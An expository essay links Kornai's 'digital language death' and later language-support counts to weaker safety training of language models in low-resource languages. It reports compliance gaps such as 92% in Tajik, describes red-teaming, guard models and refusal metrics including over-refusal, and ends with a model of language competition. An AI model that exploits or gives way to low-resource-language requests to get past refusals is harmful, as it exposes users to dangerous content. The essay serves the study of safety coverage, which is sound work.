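# Digital language death and the safety training of language models in low-resource languages

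## How languages come to be low-resource, and how models learn to refuse

Companies that release large language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, but many of these models refuse less reliably in languages with little online text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) put the same harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, in several languages. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English and 92.0% in Tajik, the variety of Persian spoken in Tajikistan.

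Tajik is a low-resource language, meaning it has little usable digital text. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have even less. The linguist András Kornai argued in *Digital Language Death* (2013) that over 95% of languages had already lost the chance to come into everyday digital use.

### Pre-training and web text

Developers build a language model in two stages. The first and much larger stage is pre-training. The model predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a text, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Its knowledge of Tajik, for example, comes from the Tajik text in its training data, plus anything that carries over from other languages.

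The method needs far more text than anyone could commission, so developers take it from the web. *Natural language processing for African languages* (Adelani, 2025) reports that the early multilingual model mBERT learned from about 100 gigabytes of Wikipedia, while the later XLM-R learned from 2.4 terabytes of web pages. Those pages came from Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that archives more than two billion web pages roughly once a month and gives the archive away. Common Crawl says that filtered versions of its archive supplied over 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, and a Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 large models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on such versions.

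The archive's pages are very unevenly divided among languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares in a 2026 crawl: English has 41.06% of the pages, German 5.98%, Icelandic 0.038% and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, 0.0001%. In a crawl of two billion pages, that would be about 800 million pages in English and 2,000 in Dzongkha. Burkert and colleagues also had over 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back again. The quality of these round-trip translations had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share, although the penalty for small languages is shrinking with successive models. The amount of text probably doesn't explain all of that correlation, since the big laboratories also do more post-training work on the languages with the largest shares.

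A language can have many speakers but little text. About 80 million people speak Tagalog, but it makes up 0.010% of the crawl, a quarter of Icelandic's share, because the Philippine web is largely in English. Across much of Africa, as Adelani describes, schools, governments and businesses use English, French and Portuguese. Schools often punish pupils for speaking anything else, and many speakers of languages without national status never learn to write them.

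The text that does exist can also be narrow. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2, a large web corpus for training models, to state media. For many African languages, the most dependable source is the Bible, which provides 8,000 to 30,000 verses. If a model's training text in a language is mostly scripture and official news, it probably contains few examples of people asking one another for help, whether with harmful tasks or harmless ones.

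### Safety training, and where language enters it

After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous questions. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Companies use different methods and rarely publish them in full, but the main techniques are well known.

Developers usually begin by having contractors or another model write example requests with good replies. For a harmful request, the good reply is a refusal. Training then raises the probability of each example reply, using much the same method as pre-training. Ten thousand English examples of refusal directly teach a model to refuse in English, but they teach it to refuse in Khmer only if the behavior transfers between the two languages.

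Next come preference judgements. The model writes two answers to one request and a judge picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the judges are people, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The judge is equally likely to prefer either answer when their scores are equal, and prefers A about 88% of the time when A scores two points higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model does much of the judging by comparing the answers against a written list of principles.

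Preference data is expensive to collect in a language with few available annotators, because human judges have to be able to read the answers. An AI judge can replace them, but its judgments are unreliable if it handles the language poorly. Burkert and colleagues make this point about AI judges of translation, which are least reliable in the low-resource languages where help is most needed. If the preference data contains no Khmer, the reward model has to extrapolate from other languages to score a Khmer answer.

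In red-teaming, testers pose as attackers and look for requests that still draw a harmful answer after safety training. Developers turn these failures into new training examples. The testers cover only the languages they use, so if nobody tries Khmer, a weakness in Khmer yields no training examples and does not appear in the developer's safety report.

Many companies add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the user's request or the language model's answer for harmful content. It has its own training data, so it can cover different languages from the model it protects. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes SEALGuard, a guard model built for nine Southeast Asian languages, which improved on the defence success rate of the better-known LlamaGuard by 48%.

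A review of 50 studies found that most safety methods were designed mainly for English and depend on labelled data and human feedback that most languages lack. If a developer has supplied neither for a language, a model can refuse requests in that language only through cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned from training in one language appears in another. A language's safety coverage is the extent to which safety training and testing together include it.

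### Three ways to measure resources

Developers seldom disclose which languages they used in pre-training or how much of each, so researchers use proxies. The most common is a language's share of Common Crawl. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. These shares are less exact than they look, because a program called CLD2 guesses the language of each page and Common Crawl counts only the first language that CLD2 returns. CLD2 can identify 160 languages, so Common Crawl has no share to report for any others.

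*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted languages into six classes, from 0 ("The Left-Behinds") to 5 ("The Winners"). It used the number of Wikipedia pages, as a proxy for raw text, and the number of labelled datasets in two research catalogues. Class 0 held 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers, while class 5 held seven languages. Safety researchers still cite the scheme, though it predates the present generation of chatbots.

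The third measure is the number of speakers. The table shows all three measures for each language. Speaker counts and web shares come from Burkert and colleagues, and classes come from Joshi and colleagues.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Class in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 5 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 5 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 3 |
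| Korean | 80 | 0.84% | 4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 1 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% | 2 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The measures can diverge widely for a single language, as they do for Somali. Joshi and colleagues opened their paper with two unnamed languages of broadly similar size, which they identified in a talk as Dutch and Somali. Dutch had 29 million speakers, two million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets. Somali had 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and two datasets, which put it in class 1. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives more recent and closer counts of 25 million first-language speakers for Somali and 24 million for Dutch.

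Adelani objected that Wikipedia is a poor guide to how much text a language has, and re-sorted the African languages by the size of their text in a corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Somali, with 1,560 megabytes, rose from class 1 to class 3, while Wolof, with 30 megabytes, fell from class 2 to class 1. Yet Somali's text is under 0.05% of the corpus, so a cut-off at 0.1% would still make it low-resource. Somali ranks beside Dutch by number of speakers, near the bottom by Wikipedia and datasets, and in the middle by volume of web text, and none of these rankings is wrong. Its 1.5 gigabytes of text may be enough for a model to learn to read Somali, even though they are a tiny fraction of the model's training data.

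Of the three, the number of speakers is the weakest guide to the resources a language will get. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, 2026) counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for about 30% of the variation in the number of models (on logarithmic scales). Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million.

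Script is a separate factor. Tajik speakers and speakers of Iranian Persian can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Iranian Persian the Arabic one. A language model works from written characters, so it gets no help from two words sounding alike. Persian falls in the middle tier of Aziz and colleagues, whereas Tajik is in class 1 of the older scheme. If a model refuses well in Persian and badly in Tajik, the cause could be the smaller amount of Tajik text, the different alphabet or both, and comparing the two languages cannot by itself show which. Script also distorts the measurements. Burkert and colleagues warn that language detection probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer, Tigrinya and Dzongkha.

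### What counts as a refusal

To measure safety behaviour, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and record the share it declines (the refusal rate) and the share it answers (the compliance rate). A careful test also includes harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal. The figures below are invented and describe a model that receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of four languages.

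| Language | Harmful: refused | Harmful: answered | Harmful: unclear | Harmless: refused | Harmless: answered | Harmless: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 5 | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| C | 90 | 7 | 3 | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 75 | 5 | 20 | 75 |

If A is English, the model has a multilingual safety gap of 50 percentage points in language B, because it refuses 90 of the harmful requests in English and 40 in B. In language C it refuses as many harmful requests as in English, but it also refuses 60 harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues account for both kinds of refusal with refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Refusal selectivity is 85 percentage points for A, 34 for B and 30 for C.

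Language D has the lowest compliance rate, 5%, but the model isn't safe there, because it mostly fails to understand the requests. Something similar happens with real models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined replies to harmful requests when the model had not called an outside tool. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, 22.2% of the replies in Lao and 20.0% in Haitian Creole were refusals, while 77.8% and 73.3% were misunderstandings or deflections about the language.

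Some studies don't count unclear replies separately. Ivanova defines compliance as everything other than refusal, so the 92.0% for Tajik would include any unclear answers. Researchers also generally use another model to classify replies, which introduces some error. When Aziz and colleagues compared their automatic judge with people on 600 replies, the two agreed 92.5% of the time, and the judge more often labeled other replies as refusals than missed real ones.

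The same process may cause both Kornai's digital language death and the multilingual safety gap, so that languages with little text, few tools and few users also continue to get little safety training. Refusal may instead transfer from well-resourced languages well enough that scarce resources don't lead to a safety gap, or developers' decisions about which languages to cover may matter more than either scarcity or transfer.

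## Kornai's account of digital language death

Linguists generally count about 2,500 of the world's 7,000 languages as endangered. Kornai (2013), in *Digital Language Death*, judged the danger to be far greater by looking at whether speakers use their language with one another on computers, phones and the web. He called the start of such use "digital ascent" and concluded that fewer than 5% of languages could still achieve it.

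Kornai had presented an earlier version in 2012 at a forum in Brussels on language technology in Europe. That year the research network META-NET judged at least 21 European languages to be "in danger of digital extinction", according to *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?* (2025). META-NET worried about languages such as Maltese, Estonian and Icelandic, which had schools and governments behind them but hardly any software. Kornai looked at every language he could find data on, and most had much less support than these.

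### Signs of death

Kornai starts from three signs that usually let linguists predict a language's death well before its last speaker dies. The first is loss of function, when other languages take over whole areas of life such as commerce. The second is loss of prestige, which shows most clearly in the attitudes of the young. The third is loss of competence, when "semi-speakers" appear who understand their elders but use a drastically simplified grammar. Field linguists have recorded this in Menomini, Gaelic and Dyirbal.

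Each sign of language death has a digital form. A language loses digital functions when its speakers text, email, shop and deal with officials in another language. It loses prestige when people come to feel that whatever isn't on the web doesn't exist. In *Language death in the digital age*, Kornai (2012) framed the test of competence as whether parents can raise a digital native in their language.

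A language can fail all of these tests while families still speak it at home, which is why Kornai's figure is much worse than the usual one. Languages are usually rated on EGIDS, a 13-step scale that runs from 0 for international languages to 10 for extinct ones and depends largely on official use, literacy and whether children learn the language. On that scale, 17% of languages are endangered or extinct and another 20% are vulnerable, which leaves 63% that look more or less healthy.

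Kornai sorted languages into four digital classes. "Thriving" languages have very large communities of native and foreign users online, and "vital" languages are in active use on a smaller scale. "Heritage" languages have digital material, but no native speakers communicate in them digitally. "Still" languages have no detectable digital presence. He counted heritage and still languages as digitally dead, comparing online recordings of folk poetry to dodo skeletons in a museum.

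### What the study measured

Kornai assessed languages on five factors. For community size, he wanted to count the people who actively write and talk in the language online, since watching or reading in a bigger language does not help a small one and may harm it. For prestige, he asked whether young people think the language suits digital life. For identity function, he asked whether a living community regards the language as its own. Classical Chinese fails this test, although its Wikipedia had nearly 3,000 articles and over 30,000 users who had learned it as a second language.

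The fourth factor was software, which he ranked in three stages. Speakers first need a way to type and display their script, then word-level tools such as spellcheckers, then sentence-level tools such as machine translation. The second stage is hard because a spellchecker requires an agreed spelling. English reached that point only in the 15th century, largely through the printer William Caxton, and some communities don't want a standard imposed on them.

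The fifth was Wikipedia. Kornai summed up its importance as "No wikipedia, no ascent." He argued that Wikipedia is always among the first places where speakers of a language gather online to write, so the lack of a Wikipedia in that language is a bad sign.

Ideally, Kornai would have measured the share of the world's calls, texts and posts in each language. Nobody had such data, so he used public text and other proxies. Between June 2012 and March 2013 he collected these into a table of 8,426 languages and 92 variables. The largest source was Ethnologue, SIL International's register of languages, which then listed 7,776 languages. Kornai added ancient languages, constructed languages and some not yet in the register. The variables included speaker numbers, EGIDS level, Microsoft and Apple support, spellcheckers, online Bibles, and results from the Crúbadán Project, which searches the web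 for text in small languages.

Kornai corrected Wikipedia article counts because volunteers had inflated some editions with machine-made entries. He counted a page as real only if it had at least one paragraph with as much information as 450 characters of German, and he adjusted for scripts that convey more information per character. After this correction, the Wikipedia in Volapük, a constructed language, fell from 37th place to 163rd.

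### Seeds and classifiers

Kornai picked clear examples of each class, called seeds, and used a statistical program to learn what set the classes apart. He thought it would be arbitrary to set thresholds by hand, for instance by calling any language with over 100,000 digital natives thriving.

| Class | Languages in a seed set | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving | 16 | Languages with the fullest software support, such as English, Japanese and Finnish |
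| Vital | 40 | A random draw from 84 hand-picked languages, such as Slovak, Hausa and Kyrgyz |
| Heritage | 8 | Hand-picked languages such as Sanskrit, Coptic and Manx |
| Still | 75 | A random draw from 6,541 languages with no Wikipedia, Bible, spellchecker or other trace in his sources |

The program was a multinomial logistic classifier. It gives a language a score *z* for each class by multiplying each variable by a weight and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

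P(class k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)).

Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the seed languages' known classes, and the classifier can then classify every other language. With only two classes, the formula reduces to the logistic function, which is also used in safety training to convert reward scores into preference probabilities.

Kornai's first attempt was right only about 40% of the time, because speaker numbers and Wikipedia sizes span many orders of magnitude and the largest languages outweighed all the others. He switched to logarithms, which make the step from 1,000 speakers to 10,000 count as much as the step from one million to ten million. Accuracy on seeds held back from training rose to between 86% and 100%, and it remained high when he cut the variables from 33 to as few as six.

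Kornai deliberately chose seeds far from any boundary, so those accuracies are weak evidence of how well the classifiers handle doubtful languages. The 6,541 languages with no trace make up 78% of the table and would presumably count as dead under any method. Of the remaining 1,885, the classifiers labeled roughly four in five as dead.

The best predictor of digital status was the traditional one, the EGIDS level, which every model selected. The next most useful variables were the quality of the Wikipedia, the number of native speakers, the size of the Crúbadán crawl and the existence of a free spellchecker. Under 5% of the classifiers selected the number of texts in the Open Language Archives Community, a network of scholarly archives, and in those it had on average a fifth of the weight of the leading variable. Kornai took this as a clear demonstration that conservation has a negligible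 effect on ascent.

The inference is hasty because a small weight means only that archived texts add little to a prediction once the model includes a language's EGIDS level and speaker numbers. It doesn't measure the effect of archiving more. Linguists also direct much of their archiving at languages in trouble, so archives could do some good and still fail to predict success. These objections don't affect his more modest point that an archive built by outside scholars doesn't by itself get speakers texting each other.

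### Why there are several totals

Anyone who quotes the paper has a choice of numbers.

| Languages | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| About 170 | Ascending or already ascended, by the votes of ten classifiers |
| About 140 | Borderline in the same vote |
| 377 ± 36 | Vital or thriving, averaged over 200 classifiers with varying seeds |
| About 420 | The same average with one standard deviation added |
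| Under 250 | Ascending languages in the paper's conclusion, which also expects about 250 survivors |

The vote puts doubtful languages in a separate category. In the second exercise, each classifier had to call every language alive or dead, so some of the doubtful ones were counted as alive. To be generous, Kornai then added the margin of error to the living count, which strictly gives 413. The corresponding estimate for dead languages was 8,049 ± 36, or 95.5% of the table, the source of the claim that over 95% of languages have lost the capacity to ascend. When he used completely separate seeds for each pair of classifiers, the estimate for dead languages was 8,008 ± 69.

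Kornai's lowest figure, 250, involves his own judgement of individual cases. About half of the borderline languages resemble Moroccan Arabic, a spoken dialect whose signs of digital life come from standard Arabic, so he expected no more than a third of them to become vital. He thought another 20 or so might emerge from the Wikipedia Incubator, where volunteers build trial editions. He never writes out the sum, but adding 170, a third of 140 and 20 gives 237, which is close to his figure.

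The margins cover only the choice of seeds, so they understate how uncertain the result is. For heritage languages, the margin is larger than the estimate itself (289 ± 308), which means that the classifiers could hardly agree on which dead languages were "heritage" and which were "still". The survival rate also depends on which languages are counted, and the table includes extinct and constructed ones. Out of the roughly 7,000 living languages, 420 survivors would be 6% and 250 would be just under 4%.

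### Nynorsk, Mandinka and Haitian Creole

Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Bokmål had about seven times as many users as Nynorsk, and the Bokmål Wikipedia was four times the size of the Nynorsk one. But Kornai found 1,620 million words of Bokmål on Norwegian websites and only 26 million of Nynorsk, a ratio of 62 to one. If Nynorsk users had written as much online per person as Bokmål users, there would have been about 230 million words of Nynorsk. Much of the Nynorsk he found was government text, which officials publish in both forms, so he estimated that Nynorsk made up well under 1% of what ordinary users write.

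Kornai called this an almost laboratory-pure example of lost prestige, because Nynorsk users are rich, well connected and backed by the state. Software may explain some of the difference, though, since Apple offered its whole operating system in 16 languages that included Bokmål but not Nynorsk. Nynorsk also hasn't faded on Wikipedia since then. In December 2026 it has about 182,000 articles to Bokmål's 697,000, still close to one to four.

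Mandinka, a West African language, had 1.35 million speakers and official status in Senegal and the Gambia, and was well regarded by speakers of all ages. But fewer than 1% could read and write it, and its trial Wikipedia had not attracted a single native speaker. Kornai considered its failure inevitable. Kanuri, also West African, had 3.76 million speakers and its own radio and television broadcasts. Its Wikipedia closed for lack of content and community, and the Crúbadán Project found only three documents in Kanuri. People who don't write these languages on paper are unlikely to write them on a phone, even if the software supports them.

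Every language pair that Google Translate offered at the time joined vital or thriving languages, except the pair of French and Haitian Creole. Google preferred to have about a billion words of text in each language and a million words of matching translations. Vital languages could supply that much without great difficulty, but the average language had only a few thousand words in the Crúbadán crawl. Kornai credits the exception to DARPA, the American military's research agency, which had given Haitian Creole special attention. He doubts that anyone would otherwise have built translation for it, and he sees no reason to think that Haiti's own government would or could have paid.

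So an outside funder can supply a tool that a language's own text and market would not have produced, and so can a developer acting on a whim. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, the *Star Trek* language, in May 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had no machine translation. Kornai would not have called either tool an ascent, because ascent depends on what speakers do, but both cases count against the idea that scarcity alone decides which languages get technology.

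### One moment in time

Kornai describes his study as "synchronic only", meaning that it classifies languages at a single point in time. None of the formulas has a term for time, and no variable feeds back into another. He did not follow any language from one class to the next or estimate how often such moves happen.

In his prose, Kornai describes parts of a feedback loop in which machine translation needs text, text needs writers, and writers need standard spelling and tools. His data also show that tools tend to occur together. A language with some keyboard support from Apple or Microsoft had a 68% chance of having a spellchecker, compared with 1.1% for a language without it. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would a common cause, such as a wealthy state that attracts both keyboards and spellcheckers. Later researchers would need models of how languages compete over time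 to distinguish the two explanations, because data from a single point in time cannot.

Kornai predicts that no clever policy could avoid or much reduce the die-off, because "the deed is already done". The classifiers found that about 8,000 languages resembled his examples of heritage and still languages in 2013, but this doesn't show whether those languages could change later. His claim that they could not may be right, but it rests on his reading of history. In his view, digital literacy requires a publishing industry, years of schooling and trained computational linguists. He also thought digital survival was essentially impossible for local varieties such as Piedmontese, in northern Italy, which had already lost prestige and core functions to a standard language by the time of the Industrial Revolution.

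### Was it too early to say?

In *Assessing Digital Vitality*, a talk at a 2016 workshop on under-resourced languages, Maik Gibson, a linguist at SIL International, asked whether it was too early to decide that 95% of languages were digitally still. The web is used mostly for formal prose, which speakers of many languages have always written in a more prestigious language. Texting is closer to conversation, so people readily use their home language for it, often with improvised spelling. Web crawlers do not collect these messages, and a language-identification program given them might not recognise the language.

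Gibson proposed dividing the still class into emergent languages, which people already text in, and latent languages, which meet the conditions for texting but are not yet used for it. Those conditions are that parents pass the language on, there is some model for writing it, phones and coverage exist, fonts are available, and the community wants to use it digitally. He also removed heritage from the progression, because an archive is a worthwhile goal in itself and does not lead to everyday use. His central hypothesis was that texting is a necessary step to lasting digital use, though he admitted that it needed more evidence.

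Kornai had conceded part of this, saying that he had to ignore mobile phones for lack of data. The omission matters a good deal for a claim about whether languages are dead, since texting is the kind of two-way use by which he defined ascent. It matters less for the supply of training text. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, say of their own web-based measure that private messages do not go into language models, so a language can be widely used on WhatsApp and still be missing from the training data. Gibson meant his extra levels for people trying to help a particular language, and did not think they would work for mass comparison by web crawling.

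The Digital Language Diversity Project offered another alternative, a scale with six levels. According to Khanna and Li, it evaluates a language's capacity, presence and performance across several digital domains. The scale doesn't show that Kornai's count was wrong, but it can place languages at intermediate levels, whereas his has only a borderline group between still and vital, made up of languages his classifiers disagreed about.

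For *Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale*, Simons, Thomas and White (2022) licensed Kornai's software and replicated his results with his help, then decided to build something different. They objected that he had used speaker numbers and EGIDS levels to predict digital status, so a language's offline health partly determined its digital score. They wanted results that were the same on every run and that a reader could trace to a cause. They also thought he had failed to separate how well scholars have preserved a language digitally, how much its speakers use it, and how well software supports it.

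### What later counts found

Simons and colleagues measured only support. They scraped the list of languages that each of 143 digital tools offers and sorted the tools into seven kinds, from websites with content in many languages up to virtual assistants such as Siri. A language scores from 0 to 4 on each kind, depending on how many tools of that kind cover it, for a maximum total of 28.

Adding up the scores makes sense only if support comes in a regular order, so that a language with a virtual assistant nearly always has machine translation and a spellchecker too. The authors checked this with Loevinger's coefficient,

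H = 1 − (observed exceptions to the order) / (exceptions expected if the items were unrelated).

The scale scored 0.825, and anything above 0.5 indicates a strong scale. A language has an even chance of getting its first spellchecker once it has 3.6 other points on the scale, but needs 23.4 for an even chance of getting its first virtual assistant.

The results for 7,829 languages appear below, with the typical support at each level as described in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024).

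| Level | Typical support | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | Everything below, plus virtual assistants | 33 | English, Hungarian |
| Vital | Several tools of each kind below, plus some speech processing | 95 | Nepali, Tongan |
| Ascending | Some spell checking, translated software or machine translation | 401 | Greenlandic, Hunsrik |
| Emerging | Some digital content or a way to encode the script | 3,304 | Dogri, Michif |
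| Still | None | 3,996 | Aimaq, Yurok |

The figures of over 8,000 dead languages in 2013 and 3,996 "still" languages in 2022 don't necessarily show an improvement, because the meaning of "still" changed. One Bible website is enough to lift a language out of the bottom level in the 2022 assessment, while Kornai would have counted that language as dead unless native speakers were using it online. Latin, which Kornai classed as heritage, ranks 80th in the world by digital support.

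Kornai's 5% agrees better with the top of the scale. It falls between the share of languages at the thriving and vital levels (128 languages, or 1.6% of the total) and the share when the ascending level is included (529, or 6.8%). He had also found about a hundred "unquestionably viable" languages among those with any software support. In 2025, Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by the number of AI models available for each and found a break at a similar point, with the numbers falling much more steeply beyond rank 116. Most languages above that rank are official languages of states or international bodies. These studies measured different things, so the agreement may be partly luck, but nobody has found a large group of well-supported languages that Kornai missed. *Surveying the Technology Support of Languages* (2024) reviewed recent attempts at measurement and found a digital divide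 in every one.

It is hard to tell from this scale whether the divide has narrowed since 2022. SIL collects new data for each edition of Ethnologue, and Burkert and colleagues warn that the list of tools has grown over the editions. A language can therefore move up a level because SIL added a tool to the list.

Khanna and Li put the offline health back in, as a separate measure. They scored 7,613 languages on vitality, which combines native speakers with EGIDS level, and on digitality, which combines web pages, Wikipedia articles, AI datasets and models, and archive entries. That gives four categories:

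| Category | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

Their argument centers on the Invisible Giants, which they describe as about 2,000 languages "with millions of speakers" that are almost absent online. They blame this absence on colonial hierarchies and a lack of investment since. If each of these languages really had millions of speakers, Kornai's reliance on traditional status would look badly mistaken.

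They can't all be that large. High vitality means above the median, and a language in the middle of a list of 7,613 is small. Kornai's 16 thriving languages averaged 174.4 million native speakers and his 252 vital ones averaged 15.9 million, which comes to about 6.8 billion people when the world had about 7.2 billion. The sum is rough, since some people have two native languages and some entries overlap, but it leaves only about 400 million speakers for all the other languages combined. Spread over 2,000 languages, that would be an average of 200,000 each.

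The shares also add up to 102%, which rounding can't fully explain, and they put 60% of languages above the median for vitality, where at most half can be. The charts in Khanna and Li divide the languages at zero on a standardised score, so perhaps the cut was at the average rather than the median.

Some invisible giants exist, and Kanuri was a fair example in 2013, but the paper's opening example, Javanese, is a poor one. Javanese has over 69 million speakers and too little text for that number, but its Wikipedia has about 76,000 articles, more than the Icelandic edition, the paper's contrasting example. Most languages in the list have no Wikipedia, so Javanese can hardly be in the bottom half for digital presence.

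Khanna and Li also credit Kornai with showing that digital vitality is largely decoupled from traditional vitality, though he found traditional status to be the best predictor. One typical pair of classifiers rated 66% of the languages at EGIDS level 1, the national languages, as vital, compared with 8% at level 4 and under 1% beyond level 5. A strong position offline seems nearly necessary for digital vitality but far from sufficient, which is how so many healthy languages can be digitally absent even though traditional status is the best predictor.

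### "No wikipedia, no ascent"

In 2013 the Wikipedia Incubator had 533 proposals, more than twice the number of actual Wikipedias, so there were fewer than 270 Wikipedias at the time. By December 2026, volunteers had created 364 editions, of which 348 were active. Kornai had guessed that no more than a third of the incubator languages would make the transition to the digital age, and the growth is well within that limit even if every new edition came from the incubator group. A trial edition can take many years to become a full Wikipedia. Volunteers began one in Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, in 2005, and it became a full Wikipedia in 2020.

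Having a Wikipedia has turned out to be weak evidence of a language's digital vitality. The edition in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, is the 17th largest in the world with 1,267,000 articles, but it has 80 active users, and a Swedish programmer's bot wrote most of the text. Tongan reached the vital level for software support in 2022, yet its Wikipedia now has about 2,000 articles and ten active users. More recently, machine translation has become another way to fill a small Wikipedia with text that no speaker wrote. These cases are consistent with Kornai's account. He called a community of editors necessary but insufficient and built his page filter to catch such cases.

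Two of Kornai's gloomier predictions look less certain. He expected Nynorsk to drift into heritage status and rated the chances of any minority language of the British Isles as "rather slim", but Nynorsk and Welsh still have small communities writing on Wikipedia. Nynorsk has 220 active users, while Welsh has 178 and 285,000 articles. By contrast, Komi, a language of northern Russia that he presented as an optimistic case among struggling languages, has 12 active Wikipedia users.

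Machine translation has spread faster than Kornai expected. In June 2024, Google announced that it was adding 110 languages to Google Translate, for a total of 243. One of them was Manx, which Kornai had used as a clear example of a heritage language. Translation no longer requires a billion words in each language, so a language can now have a translation tool without first having the community that Kornai thought was necessary. Having the tool does not mean that speakers will use the language online.

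If the slogan means that a Wikipedia is necessary, only a language with lively two-way digital use and no Wikipedia could disprove it. The most likely counterexamples are languages that people text in but seldom write elsewhere, and neither Kornai's crawl nor the later counts could detect them. His classifiers could not test the rule either, because he had chosen the seed languages for the "still" class partly for having no Wikipedia. The forecast of a small, well-supported core has held up so far, but the claim that the remaining languages can no longer join it is unproven. Simons and colleagues called for a worldwide measure of digital use to go with their measure of support. They expected the usage data to be much harder to get, since technology companies typically don't share usage figures by language.

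## How a shortage of text and tools sustains itself

Kornai's classifiers sorted languages as they stood in 2013 but did not model how a language moves from one class to another. *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (Abrams and Strogatz, *Nature*, 2003) had already described such changes for spoken languages, using a model of two languages competing for speakers. In the model, a language with too few speakers or too little status keeps losing speakers until none remain. A language with little digital text may decline in a similar way, but the process involves fonts, web crawls and training data, and researchers have measured only parts of it.

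### The Abrams-Strogatz model

Everyone in the model belongs to a population of constant size and speaks either language X or language Y. People switch to X more readily when X has more speakers and higher status. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* gives the equation as

dx/dt = (1 − x) · x^a · s − x · (1 − x)^a · (1 − s).

Here x is the fraction of people who speak X, and dx/dt is how fast that fraction changes. The status of X is s, a number between 0 and 1, and the status of Y is 1 − s. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012) describes the higher-status language as the one that gives a person more possibilities in social and personal life. The exponent a, known as volatility, determines how strongly a language's share of speakers affects the rate at which each outsider joins it. If a is 1, halving the share halves that rate. If a is 1.31,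 halving the share cuts the rate by about 60%.

The first term is the flow into X, which is the fraction of people who speak Y times the rate at which each of them switches. The second term is the flow out of X, calculated the same way from the fraction who speak X.

The fraction stops changing when the two flows are equal. That happens if everyone speaks X or everyone speaks Y, and it can also happen somewhere in between. To find that point, set the two terms equal and divide both by x(1 − x):

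x^(a−1) · s = (1 − x)^(a−1) · (1 − s).

Rearranging gives

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a−1)).

If a is greater than 1, this is a tipping point. X grows until everyone speaks it if it starts just above this point, and dies out if it starts just below. If a is less than 1, the population instead settles at this point and both languages survive.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of declining languages, including Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua. Seoane and Mira (2017) report in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* that the fits covered up to 42 language pairs and consistently put *a* above 1, at about 1.31.

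Suppose a language has a status of 0.4. The right-hand side is then 1.5^(1/0.31), or about 3.70, so x is 3.70/4.70, which is about 79%. The language needs more than 79% of the speakers to survive. If it starts with 70%, it gains 7.5% of the population per unit of time and loses 8.7%, so it dies out despite its large majority. The same calculation for other levels of status gives these thresholds:

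| Status of the language | Share of speakers it needs to survive |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 79% |
| 0.45 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 6% |

High status can therefore make up for small numbers, though a language with 1% of the speakers would need a status above 0.80.

The thresholds depend heavily on a. With a status of 0.4, the language needs 69% of the speakers if a is 1.5 and 98% if a is 1.1, so the 79% figure is an illustration and shouldn't be applied to a real community. Abrams and Strogatz also fitted their equation to languages that were already in decline, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often two languages end up coexisting.

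### Adding people who speak both

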